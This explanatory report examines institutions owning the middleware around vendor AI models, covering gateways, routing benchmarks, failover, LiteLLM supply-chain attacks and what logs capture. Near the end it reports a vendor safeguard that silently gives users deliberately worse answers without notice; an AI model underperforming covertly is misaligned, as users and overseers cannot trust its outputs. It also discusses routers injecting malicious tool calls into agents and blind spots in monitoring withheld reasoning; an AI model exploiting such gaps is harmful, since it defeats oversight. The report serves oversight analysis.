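# Owning the middleware around vendor AI models: oversight, switching and monitoring

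## The layer between an institution and an AI model, and what is claimed for it

Most institutions that use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, buy access from the companies that trained the models. The middleware layer is the ordinary software between an institution's staff and the company's model: the page where people type their questions, the rules about who may log in, the records of questions and answers, and the code that picks a model to answer. Consultants, software firms and some government officials advise institutions to own this layer even if they rent everything beyond it. They argue that ownership lets an institution oversee the model, swap it for another and notice when something goes wrong.

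The vendor is the company that trains the model and supplies access to it. The deployer is the institution that uses the model. The host operates the computers that run the model, and may be the vendor, a cloud company, a contractor or the deployer itself. Training produces a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, which determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model without the vendor's help.

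### One question, from a desk to a model and back

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology and runs shared services for the rest of the federal government, operates USAi, a platform that gives federal staff access to models from several vendors. GSA's own employees also use USAi, and the agency's privacy impact assessment of that use (GSA, 2026) is detailed enough to trace a single question through the system. For example, an employee might upload a long report and ask for a summary, one of the general uses that GSA's AI Oversight Committee has approved.

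The employee logs in through GSA's identity system, so the platform can attach a name, work email address and role to everything that follows. Ordinary users can see only their own prompts (the text they send), files and answers, and they cannot opt out of the audit log.

The application, here a chat page, adds a "system prompt" before it sends anything on. This is a set of standing instructions that the employee does not write. GSA's *API Documentation* (an API is the channel through which one program sends requests to another) gives some of the instructions used in USAi's chat page. They tell the model to act as an assistant working for a government agency, to recommend no particular company or political view, and to steer conversations away from explicit or illegal content. GSA can rewrite these instructions, which will change the model's answers to some degree without changing its weights.

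The next component is the gateway, which every request to a model passes through. It checks permissions, forwards the request to a model and writes a record. Choosing which model answers is called routing. GSA's IT office runs the gateway for USAi. It keeps raw prompts and answers for 30 days, and redacted copies for analysis and product improvement. Records like these, together with times, costs and user names, make up a system's telemetry. Few people can read them in full. Support staff get limited access when an incident requires it, and security staff get the audit logs. The gateway can also refuse requests. If an agency's own programs call the models, the agency can set a weekly budget per person, and further requests return an error once that person has spent it.

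The request then reaches a host, a cloud service that processes the employee's text and can supply filters. GSA's documentation refers to three hosts for the platform: Microsoft's Azure, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock. For OpenAI and xAI models, GSA has switched on a Microsoft filter for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content. If the filter detects any, the caller gets an error instead of an answer. Programs that call models from Google, Anthropic or Meta get only the model providers' safeguards, and GSA expects agencies to add their own.

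It is hard to establish whether the vendor receives users' prompts. GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy* told users that the companies supplying the models have no access to prompts, responses or documents. But GSA's 2026 assessment lists "AI service providers" among the recipients of prompts and responses, under contracts that forbid training on government data. Both statements can be true if the service providers are the cloud hosts, which is probably what GSA means. However, the assessment elsewhere attributes the processing to "AI model providers", and it names no companies. The vendor certainly controls the model, since it trained the weights and decides when to retire a release.

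The answer comes back by the same route, and the gateway logs it. GSA does not verify the answer before it reaches the employee. The employee is responsible for checking it, and the office may also review the summary before relying on it.

### Four arrangements

USAi is one way of putting these pieces together. Institutions commonly choose among four such arrangements, which differ in who holds the interface, who holds the logs and who can switch the model off.

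| Arrangement | Interface | Logs | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use the vendor's own chat product | Vendor | Vendor, with some retention settings open to the customer | Vendor for the service; deployer for its own staff's accounts |
| The deployer's gateway calls the vendor's API | Deployer | Deployer and, by default, vendor | Deployer at the gateway; vendor at the API |
| A cloud company or contractor resells the model | Deployer or reseller | Host, plus the deployer if it runs a gateway; sometimes the vendor | Deployer at its gateway; host; vendor through its terms |
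| The weights run inside the deployer's network | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |

The vendor's own chat product needs the least work from the customer. Will (2026), in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, reported a federal agreement for such a product, with charges that now depend on consumption. OpenAI lets qualifying organisations set how long it retains their data, and customers can control their own encryption keys (*Business data privacy, security, and compliance*). The records are still stored on the vendor's systems, however, and may stay there longer than API traffic does. Anthropic normally deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, but its chat products keep saved conversations so that people can return to them (*How long do you store my organization’s data?*).

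A deployer that builds its own page and gateway gets its own log, but the vendor can also keep records. OpenAI generates abuse-monitoring logs for all API use by default and keeps them for up to 30 days. These logs may contain prompts and answers, and a customer needs OpenAI's approval to have its content left out. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers (programs that label text as harmful or harmless) even for customers whose prompts and answers it has agreed not to store.

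Resale is the least clear of the four. Microsoft sells both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through one service, Foundry. Microsoft hosts the OpenAI models, OpenAI does not receive the prompts, and authorised Microsoft employees may read text that the abuse-monitoring system has flagged. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* describes a model that runs in Azure but that Anthropic itself operates, as the data processor. InfoQ (2026) noted from Microsoft's documentation that automatic safeguards can flag content for Anthropic's reviewers, so text can leave Azure in exceptional cases. Two requests from the same gateway to the same reseller can therefore reach different companies, depending on which model the user picked.

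Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has another arrangement, in which AWS handles the review that Anthropic requires. AWS's *Data retention* limits Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 to customers who let AWS keep their prompts and answers for up to 30 days and let its staff review them, unless the customer has won an exemption. AWS does not pass the text to Anthropic, but Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies Anthropic's policies to these models on every platform that offers them. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, security analysts at Securosis complained that customers could use it on Bedrock only by consenting to share their text with Anthropic, a condition AWS has since replaced. AWS may also suspend a customer that breaks the applicable terms or fails to answer its emails about a suspected violation, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

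A deployer controls all of the interface, logs and off switch only when the model's weights run on its own machines, which requires a vendor willing to publish the weights or hand them over. *Own the Interface* (2026), by the software consultancy Improving, describes a modest version of this setup, in which a laptop with plenty of memory runs a small model such as Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. The consultancy concedes that this is not suited to work that needs the most capable models. The vendor has also already decided what the model learned, even when the deployer runs it locally.

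The table also doesn't distinguish between holding logs and searching them, which different parties can do. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme in which customers store monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys, while Anthropic's automated systems search the data and send customers any warnings. Anthropic wants the data stored because serious misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, and a check that examines each request alone and then discards it would miss the pattern.

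### The case for owning the layer

GSA officials make the claim for government. Zach Whitman, the agency's chief AI officer, contrasted USAi with commercial products in which user data stays abstract: "we give you full access to the broad telemetry" (Nextgov/FCW, *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says*, 2026). He added that an agency should choose the right tool while "making sure that you're not beholden to that thing". At the launch in August 2025, Dave Shive, GSA's chief information officer, had described a "model garden" from which staff could pick, because models have different strengths and weaknesses and no single vendor covers every strength (FedScoop, *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*).

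Officials claim the telemetry can do more than count users. Whitman told FedTech's *Tech Trends 2026* (2025) that agencies can see which parts of the organisation use AI, for what categories of task, and how far that use matches their priorities. They can also use the same figures to work out when a flat price per seat would cost less than paying by use. On its page for *Console*, the part of USAi that administrators use, GSA offers to help them track how their teams handle sensitive information and spot compliance problems early.

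GSA has an interest in USAi because it runs the platform and now charges for it. Agencies pay a platform fee plus the cost of their usage, according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026), in which GSA's AI architecture lead also described work on standardising telemetry. FedTech has a commercial parent too, the technology reseller CDW. For every agency except GSA, USAi is a layer that another institution owns, and Whitman volunteered the main weakness of the offer in the week after the launch. He said in FedScoop's *GSA AI chief* (2025) that with a shared service "You don't have full control over it", or complete autonomy over which models to use.

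Software firms make the argument more bluntly. Improving, which sells help with this kind of project, writes that "Whoever owns the interface to AI inference owns the leverage." Inference means running a model to get an answer. Improving argues that a company whose programs call a vendor directly has to absorb every price rise, outage, change of terms and retirement of a model. With a gateway in between, it says, the company's staff can log which user sent which prompt to which model, strip out sensitive data before it leaves, cap a team's spending and send easy requests to a cheaper model. When a vendor retires a model, they can change a setting at the gateway without changing the applications. Improving also recommends buying models through a large cloud company as the first step, but admits that a customer who stops there is locked in to that company.

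Mozilla.ai, which builds the open-source gateway Otari, extends this argument in *Open Source Is Not a Virtue*. In its view, models come and go within months, so the lasting value lies in the system around them, which assembles context, chooses models, handles model failures and evaluates results. Mozilla.ai warns that an institution renting this system from a gateway company becomes dependent on that company instead of a model vendor, and the company may change its prices, change direction or sell itself to a competitor. It therefore argues for source code that the institution can inspect, modify and keep running. It says AI coding agents now make this practical, answering the usual objection that few teams have the time or skill to work on such code. The essay accepts that an institution needs to own only the dependencies that determine how the system behaves.

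This engineering argument is reasonable, and so is Improving's, but neither firm backs its argument with a count of models replaced or problems caught. GSA could not do so either when Whitman spoke to FedTech in December 2025; he thought it was too early to tell what effect USAi was having.

### The objection from accountability

Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?*, warn instead that reliance on private AI moves policymaking out of Congress and the civil service and into procurement. They were writing for the legal site Lawfare after the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over permitted uses of Claude. Once an AI system runs a whole process, or shapes the decisions within it, the policy that matters in practice is how officials configure and deploy the tool, which the purchase contract largely settles. A regulation has to go through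 public notice and comment, but procurement lacks most of those safeguards, and political appointees can dominate it more easily. Career officials who might have noticed and reported unlawful conduct also have a smaller part in the work.

They also doubt that government can stop relying on a vendor whose model is built into so many other products. Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon all build Claude into services that federal agencies use, and it is hard to tell afterwards which software Anthropic's coding tool helped write. They propose statutory limits on what contractors may supply to the military and, in the longer run, AI that career civil servants design and develop.

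Goodwin and Salem do not discuss gateways, but their argument partly supports using one and partly shows its limits. Part of their worry is that a single private company can destabilise critical functions of government. A gateway with several vendors behind it is meant to address that problem, at least for the requests that pass through it, which may not include requests to Claude inside a contractor's product. The rest of their worry would remain even if the gateway worked perfectly. If configuration is policy, an agency that takes over the layer moves some policy from a vendor's staff to its own, and the public still has no say in it. Ownership can at most give the institution control, and it is up to law and politics to make the institution accountable.

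### Three tests

Control by the institution is still too vague to check, because people who recommend owning the layer tend to treat several benefits as one. Control covers three benefits, and an institution could have any one of them without the others.

Oversight is the ability to know how people use a model and how it behaves, and to restrict or stop it. Whether the owner of the layer actually has this ability depends on access rights, contracts and where the weights are held, and may differ between the owner's own gateway and the machines beyond it.

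Switchability is the ability to replace one model with another at an acceptable cost, delay and loss of quality. Its opposite is lock-in, where leaving a supplier costs so much that the customer stays despite preferring an alternative. Offering many models does not show that the layer's owner can switch between them quickly enough for the change to be useful. GSA offers models from five vendors through one API, but warns that they may respond differently to the same request and that agencies should re-run their tests after a switch. A record of an actual replacement, with dates and costs, would be better evidence.

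Monitoring capacity is the ability to find problems in the records and act on them in time. Holding the records doesn't demonstrate this ability, because an agency could store every prompt for 30 days and delete them on schedule without anyone looking at them. The evidence has to be problems that the layer's owner has found.

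## How a gateway handles a request and chooses a model

An institution that owns its middleware applies most of its rules at the gateway. Traditional gateways, which long predate language models, count requests and forward their contents without reading them. According to LiteLLM's *What Is an AI Gateway?*, a gateway for AI traffic must count tokens (the word fragments by which vendors bill), distinguish between model versions, and read each prompt to filter or redact it. LiteLLM makes an open-source gateway of the same name, which many teams run on their own servers.

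### The steps, and where the owner can block

Gateway products order their steps differently, but the logic is much the same. Suppose again that an employee uploads a long report and asks for a summary.

The gateway first identifies who is asking, from a login or from a key that the application sends. It then checks whether that person may use the requested model and whether they have reached a limit on requests or spending. Redpanda, a data-software company with its own gateway, treats each limit as a separate decision to allow or deny. Spending limits are inexact because the vendor charges for the answer as well as the question, and the gateway can only estimate the answer's length in advance. The *AI Gateway Guide*, from the gateway maker API7, warns that the units and the timing of enforcement depend on the product. With some products, presumably, an employee can exceed the budget with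 one long answer and be blocked only on the next request.

The gateway then checks the text itself. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, has the gateway look for personal information to redact, breaches of the organisation's policies, and prompt injection, which is text written to make a model disregard its instructions. Software finds a social security number easily because of its fixed format, but it will probably miss a paragraph about an unannounced merger.

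The gateway now picks a model. Applications often request a model by an alias, such as "summaries", and the gateway looks up which models that alias currently refers to. It can translate the request only after choosing a model, because vendors expect different formats, though common API formats have reduced these differences. The gateway then attaches the institution's own key for that vendor and sends the request, so employees never need to hold the key.

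When the answer arrives, the gateway converts it back to the standard format, checks it for banned content or a malformed structure, passes it on and writes the log. If the vendor returns an error or doesn't respond, the gateway can retry or go to another vendor. Ferro's *Request lifecycle* advises capping retries, since many repeated requests can make a vendor's outage worse. The permission rules must also allow any backup vendor the gateway uses, because an agency may have cleared the employee's report for one vendor and not for the backup.

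The owner can therefore block at nearly every step, but blocking early is more effective because a refusal at the login, budget or text check keeps the report inside the institution. After the call, the owner can only withhold the answer from the employee. The vendor has already received the report and will normally charge for processing it.

### Streamed answers and tool calls

That account assumes that answers arrive whole, but chat products usually stream them, showing the words as the model produces them. A check that needs the complete answer cannot finish until the last word arrives. The owner can hold the text back until then, but the employee sees nothing while waiting. Alternatively, the gateway can check the answer in pieces, but the employee may read part of an answer that the check later rejects. Streaming also complicates recovery. The gateway can switch vendors without anyone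 noticing before the first word appears, but after that the backup model has to start the answer again, and its version may not match what the employee has already read.

Requests from agents are harder to handle. An agent is a program that lets a model take actions through software tools, for instance to search files or send an email. To use a tool, the model returns a tool call, a short structured text that names the tool and supplies the details, and the agent's software carries it out. The software then sends the result back to the model in a new request, so a single task can send dozens of requests through the gateway.

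A gateway can stop a tool call by withholding the response that contains it, if it assembles the whole call first. It cannot undo the action once the agent's software has the text, and it has no control over anything the software does without calling the model. A sequence of calls may also be harmful even if each call looks harmless. To prevent the action itself, an owner needs a control at the tool, such as an email account that cannot send to outside addresses.

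The gateway can inspect all this only because it ends the user's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the vendor, handling everything in plain text in between. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) examines what happens when a third party runs this component. An outside router can read a coding agent's instructions, source code and tool calls, and can alter the responses the agent acts on. The paper cites a measurement study of 428 such routers, in which 9 inserted malicious tool calls and 18 misused credentials passing through them. Most of the routers did neither, and they were commodity services that a government would not normally buy. The study is still a good reason to run the gateway oneself or to choose its operator very carefully.

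### Fixed rules, learned routers and cascades

*The Control Layer*, another essay by Mozilla.ai, promises routing "by cost, capability, latency, and compliance". Those goals call for different methods.

Fixed rules work well for compliance. An administrator can require that requests from the legal department go only to a model on the institution's own machines, or that all summaries go to a cheap model. These rules are crude, but they are easy to read, test and explain to an auditor, and they give the same result every time. Where the law limits who may receive certain data, the owner should apply a fixed rule first, then let any more sophisticated method choose among the remaining models.

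A learned router instead predicts, from the text of the question, how well each model would answer it. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, give a general form. For each model, the router estimates the probability p of a correct answer and combines it with a scaled cost c:

score = (1 − λ)p − λc

The owner sets λ between 0, where only accuracy counts, and 1, where only cost counts. The router picks the model with the highest score. For example, a cheap model might have p = 0.80 and c = 0.05, and an expensive one p = 0.92 and c = 0.75. At λ = 0.1 they score 0.715 and 0.753, so the router picks the expensive model. At λ = 0.3 they score 0.545 and 0.419, so it picks the cheap one. One of the simplest ways to estimate p is the nearest-neighbour method, which finds the past questions most similar to the new one and checks which models answered them correctly.

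A cascade doesn't have to predict anything before it calls a model. It tries a cheap model first, judges the answer, and escalates to a stronger model if the answer seems poor. Let the cheap call cost c₁, the strong call c₂, and let a be the share of cheap answers that the judge accepts. Every question incurs the first cost and a share (1 − a) also incurs the second, so the expected cost per question is

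c₁ + (1 − a)c₂

If a call costs $0.002 to the cheap model and $0.03 to the strong one, and the judge accepts 70% of the cheap model's answers, the average cost per request is $0.002 + 0.3 × $0.03 = $0.011, a little over a third of the cost of always using the strong model. If the judge accepts nothing, the institution pays $0.032 per request, more than if it used only the strong model. If the judge accepts everything, the cost falls to $0.002, but staff get the cheap model's mistakes.

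The formula leaves out any cost of judging the first answer. Some cascades use a confidence score that comes with the answer at no extra charge, such as the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. Others use another model to grade the answer. In the example, a grader that costs more than $0.019 per question cancels the saving. Escalated questions also take longer, since the user waits for two models in turn, and their text may go to two vendors. The cascade cannot stream the cheaper model's answer until the check is complete.

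### What the benchmarks found

Two early systems made these methods popular. FrugalGPT (2023) ran questions through models from small to large, and RouteLLM (2024) was trained on people's preferences between answers to choose between a strong model and a weak one. Models and prices have changed a lot since then. Newer benchmarks are more useful because they test many methods on the same questions with the same models.

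*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods using 33 models and 21 datasets. Its most important comparison is with the "best single" model, the one with the highest average accuracy, because an institution that sends everything to this model needs no router. The test of cost against quality used 13 leading models of the time, of which GPT-5 was the most accurate. The best routers improved on GPT-5's accuracy by up to 4% in relative terms, or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost.

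Several routers did worse than the single model. FrugalGPT and another two-model method, HybridLLM, struggled to save money without losing accuracy. The automatic router of OpenRouter, a commercial service that resells access to many models, scored 24.7% below GPT-5. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenRouter's method, because customers could not change its list of models, which differed from the list the other routers used. Even so, a customer would have got better answers by using GPT-5 for every request.

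*RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports similarly mixed results. It tested 12 routers, three of them commercial, on 8,400 questions from 44 subject categories, and compared each router with the strongest model available to it. Two open-source routers, CARROT and vLLM-SR, cut costs by roughly 35% and lost less than 2% in accuracy. Another router only matched the accuracy of its best model and cost 3.78 times as much. Commercial routers were not always better. Not Diamond's came last in the overall ranking because it often chose expensive models.

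RouterArena also reworded questions, swapped in synonyms and added typing errors to test whether each router still picked the same model. The commercial routers and several of the academic ones often did not. Two employees who ask the same thing in different words may therefore get answers from different models, and an institution that tested only one of those models has not tested everything its staff use. Most of the routers chose a model in under a tenth of a second, but two were noticeably slower because they first had to call an outside service to process the question.

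*The Routing Plateau* compares 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and finds the best ones almost level. The top five, which include the nearest-neighbour method, differ by 0.22 percentage points on average. All score far below an "oracle", a hypothetical router that already knows which models will answer correctly. The best configurations trail it by 10.6 to 29.4 points, depending on the benchmark. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports a similar gap, with the best routers about twenty points below the oracle and a few points above the best single model.

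Lu and colleagues trace most of the gap between routers and the oracle to questions that only a few models get right. On four of their five benchmarks, these make up 16% of the questions or less but account for more than half of the gap. Routers mostly learn which models are strong in general, so they miss the occasional question where a usually weaker model succeeds and stronger ones fail. Ten times as much training data, larger text encoders and further tuning added only 1.24 points on average. To check whether the oracle's lead came from lucky guesses, the researchers also sampled ten answers per model on one benchmark and counted the majority verdict, and about 93% of the gap remained.

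So the oracle is a poor guide to what an institution can expect, and router vendors shouldn't use it as one. If a router can't tell in advance which model will succeed, adding models to the gateway helps less than it seems to. Li and colleagues found diminishing returns from extra models even for the oracle, and a small, carefully chosen set did better than a larger random one.

Cascades are more promising because they decide whether to call another model after checking an answer. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, tested cascades built from a pool of eight models on five benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and coding. Two-model cascades beat the best single model affordable on the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points.

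The quality of the judge explains much of this. A confidence score can be very good at detecting the cheap model's errors and still waste money, because the expensive model often gets the same questions wrong and the institution pays for a second wrong answer. A good score identifies the questions that the cheap model gets wrong but the expensive one would get right. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B was a mediocre model to use alone, but it made the best first stage for a cascade because it was unusually good at checking its own answers.

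These experiments all depend on questions with known answers. An agency that summarises reports or drafts letters has no answer key and must build one before it can train a router or set a cascade's threshold. It must also grade each new model on the same questions before a learned router can use that model well, so routing adds to the work of switching. The savings depend on gaps in price and ability that have changed since these models were new. A sensible owner would start with the best single model and a few fixed rules, then add a two-model cascade where the volume is large and wrong answers are easy to detect. Learned routing can be worthwhile, but the owner should test it against the single model before adopting it.

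### What failover adds to reliability

Failover, which means switching to another vendor when the first one fails, is simpler to justify than routing for quality. Suppose two vendors are each available 99.5% of the time and fail independently. Both are down together with probability 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025, so at least one is available 99.9975% of the time. Using both would cut downtime from about 44 hours a year with one vendor to about 13 minutes.

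But requests also have to get through the gateway. If the gateway is available 99.9% of the time and the two vendors together provide 99.9975% availability, the whole system is available 0.999 × 0.999975 of the time, or just under 99.9%. That means about nine hours of downtime a year, nearly all of it caused by the gateway, so adding a third or fourth vendor would barely reduce it.

The assumption that vendors fail independently is also doubtful. Two vendors may run on the same cloud, and an agency may reach both through the same reseller. Suppose, for illustration, that each vendor has 99.5% availability but the shared cloud is down 0.2% of the time, taking both vendors offline. That shared outage is far more likely than both vendors failing separately at the same time.

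| Arrangement | Availability | Downtime per year |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor, called directly | 99.5% | 44 hours |
| One vendor behind a 99.9% gateway | 99.4% | 53 hours |
| Two independent vendors, gateway never fails | 99.9975% | 13 minutes |
| Two independent vendors behind a 99.9% gateway | 99.9% | 9 hours |
| Two vendors on a shared cloud behind a 99.9% gateway | 99.7% | 26 hours |

A gateway with only one vendor behind it makes the service less reliable. With two vendors, a gateway improves reliability even if they share a cloud, though by far less than the first multiplication suggests. The table does not cover the case where the gateway also runs on that cloud.

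In this arithmetic, any reply also counts as a success. Failover responds to errors and timeouts, so poor answers returned at normal speed will not trigger it. The backup model may handle the institution's prompts badly if nobody has rebuilt them for it. The backup vendor also needs enough spare capacity to take all of the institution's traffic at once, quite possibly while other customers are switching their traffic to it too.

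An owner can run several copies of the gateway in different places to reduce the risk of an outage. The owner could also give applications an emergency route straight to a vendor. This would improve availability but weaken oversight, because requests sent that way would bypass the institution's checks and logs.

### A store of keys and prompts

A gateway holds the keys to every vendor account and handles every prompt, so a break-in there exposes more than a break-in at any single application. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* makes this point about LiteLLM, a gateway that attackers compromised twice in 2026, both times through its published releases rather than its customers' servers. The article is from Mozilla.ai, which has a competing gateway.

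On March 24, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public site programmers use to install Python software. The code searched the machines that ran it for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to the attackers. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when it built its software and that attackers had compromised earlier. According to Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM had not locked the scanner to a known version, and had left long-lived publishing passwords where the scanner could reach them.

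Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives a window of about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that outside researchers discovered the attack at 11:48 and PyPI blocked downloads at 13:38, about three hours after the first upload. The blog lilMONSTER, citing PyPI's figures, gives two hours and 32 minutes. The longer estimates look right, and LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the software before 16:00 to check their systems. LiteLLM paused releases, replaced its credentials and hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

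The October attack on LiteLLM began in May, when its staff accidentally published the master key to an internal tool. They removed the file but never revoked the key. An attacker used the key on October 10 to gain control of the company's code repositories, and on October 21 had the company's own system publish a malicious version (Jensen and Wang, 2026, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*). Releases normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed that rule the same week to get releases out faster. Jensen and Wang think the attacker could have removed the rule anyway.

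The malicious version stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, according to the times in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026). Infected copies of the ready-made server package remained available for almost another hour. The malware also took the vendor keys from the gateway's own database. The security company Wiz estimated that there were about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials could access. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by October 26. LiteLLM locked its download sites, removed all but one account from its code repositories and began revoking every credential it had. Its customers had to revoke any credentials that an infected machine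 could reach.

The two attacks weaken some of the usual reassurances about owning a gateway. Mozilla.ai recommends source code that an institution can inspect, but it also notes that LiteLLM's public source code was clean throughout the March attack. The malicious code was only in the packaged release. After March, LiteLLM began digitally signing its server packages so that customers could check where they came from. The signature gave no protection in October, because the company's own system built, signed and published the malicious version. Running the official server package, which had kept customers safe in March, did not keep them safe this time. Customers of LiteLLM's hosted service also escaped the March attack, so on that occasion renting the gateway was safer than installing it oneself at the wrong moment.

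Staying on an old version isn't safe either. After the March attack, LiteLLM told customers to pin their installations to version 1.82.6 or earlier, or to wait for a verified release. Dholakia and Jaffer, in *Security Update*, later disclosed a separate flaw in the code that checks users' keys, which affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. Customers who had followed the advice and chosen 1.82.6 were exposed. Delaying each update by a few days gives others time to discover a malicious release but leaves known flaws open for longer, so somebody has to judge each case.

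Many owners neglect more basic precautions. Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways exposed to the internet. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that 9.6% of them accepted a default master key or required no login at all, which left the first step of the request path unsecured.

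## What the logs record and what monitoring they allow

A gateway finishes handling each request by writing a log entry, and when something goes wrong, the owner relies mostly on these entries to investigate. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for software records, has drafted a format for calls to AI models that gives a good idea of what a well-kept log contains.

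### One request, field by field

OpenTelemetry calls the record of one operation a span. A program that summarises a report might call a model, run a search tool and call the model again. That produces three spans, and a shared identifier links them into one "trace" that an investigator can read in order. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* name each model call after the type of operation and the model the application requested.

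Suppose the employee's report concerns a malware outbreak, and the application asks for Claude Fable 5. With invented values, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Value | What the owner learns |
|---|---|---|
| Span name | chat claude-fable-5 | The type of operation and the requested model |
| Start and end | 09:14:02 to 09:14:31 | When the call happened and how long it took |
| `gen_ai.agent.name` | report-summariser | Which application or agent made the call |
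| `gen_ai.provider.name` | anthropic | The vendor, as a best guess |
| `server.address` | api.anthropic.com | Where the gateway sent the request |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | claude-fable-5 | The model the application asked for |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | claude-opus-4-8 | The model that replied |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | 41,200 | The length of the report and instructions |
| `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | 850 | The length of the answer |
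| User (added by the gateway) | j.doe, legal department | Who asked |

If the gateway doesn't attach the user's name, the log attributes every request to the application, and an investigator has to identify the person some other way.

The two model fields differ because, in this example, one of Anthropic's safety classifiers declined the request and a second model answered it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that harmless cybersecurity work can trigger the classifier, and says customers can choose to have another Claude model take over when that happens. A gateway that logs only the requested model would attribute the summary to the wrong model. This mistake is easier to make with streaming, because if the classifier steps in halfway through an answer, the opening message has already named Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 appears only in later parts of the stream. For about an hour afterwards,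 Anthropic may send further requests in the same conversation straight to the second model. Those answers aren't marked as handovers, so the gateway has to check the model field and the list of attempts in the usage figures.

Without a fallback, the refusal reaches the gateway as a normal successful response with an unusual stop reason. An owner who monitors only error codes would not notice that staff were getting no answers.

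The vendor field can also be wrong, because many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format and software that recognises the format may assume that OpenAI is answering. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* therefore treat the provider's name as a best guess and suggest checking it against the server address and the two model names.

An owner can calculate the cost of a request from its token counts. If the vendor charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, this request would cost 41,200 × $0.000005 + 850 × $0.000025, or about 23 cents. The owner can add up these costs by person, department or application. USAi's console offers agencies similar totals.

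The software creates a separate OpenTelemetry span when it runs a tool. From that span, an investigator can see, for example, that the agent searched a case database at 09:14:10 and how long the search took. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* also provides for recording an agent's ID and description, which help tell agents apart when several share one gateway.

The table has no row for the text of the employee's prompt. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, notes that recording the text of prompts and responses is opt-in under these conventions. An institution can therefore install a standard logging tool, collect token counts, and discover only during an investigation that it never kept any prompts. OpenObserve considers the basic chat fields ready for serious use but the agent fields still unsettled. OpenTelemetry itself labels the model-call conventions "Development", so some field names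 are likely to change.

### What the gateway never receives

A log of every word that passes through the gateway still omits some of what the model did. Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and this reasoning would be very useful for finding out why an agent deleted a file. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting gives Claude customers the raw text of this reasoning. They can request a summary written by a different model, but most current Claude models return an empty field by default. Each block of reasoning comes with an encrypted copy that the customer must send back unchanged so that the model can continue its work. Anthropic also withholds some passages on safety grounds, leaving only encrypted data in their place.

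According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning to customers, but the Claude 4 models switched to summaries. The change can surprise people who assume that a log on their own machine is complete. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the session files that Anthropic's coding tool had saved to disk and finding a 600-character signature where the reasoning should have been.

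On several current models, Anthropic's classifiers can refuse a request for the model to explain its reasoning in the answer, for instance by filling in a "reasoning" field every time it calls a tool. They can treat the request as an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning, and Anthropic charges for the refusal. Some institutions may well have built audit trails on such requests. Anthropic suggests asking instead for a short explanation or a list of actions taken. Some models can also write brief progress notes between tool calls, and an owner can log summaries of those, but the model may skip them and tends to write fewer during long tasks. The owner can still tell how much reasoning there was, because Anthropic bills for all of it, so a two-line answer billed at 9,000 output tokens must have involved a lot of reasoning that the owner can't see.

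Anthropic says it provides summaries of a model's thinking to prevent misuse. That may be a good reason, but a different model writes the summaries, and the customer has no original to compare them with.

Tools that run on the vendor's servers create a similar gap. A gateway can hold back an ordinary tool call before the customer's software acts on it, but it can't hold back calls to the "server tools" described in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, which run in a loop on Anthropic's servers. The response includes these calls and their results, so the gateway can log them, but only after the tool has run. An owner who wants to approve each web search in advance has to turn off the vendor's search tool and supply another.

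A vendor can also weaken an answer without telling anyone. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it included a safeguard against people using the model to develop competing AI systems. Fortune (2026) reported that users could get a deliberately worse answer without being notified. The programmer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's description of the methods, which included changing the prompt and using "steering vectors", adjustments to the model's internal activity while it runs. Fable 5 would still produce the answer, so both model fields in the log would name it and nothing else in the entry would look unusual.

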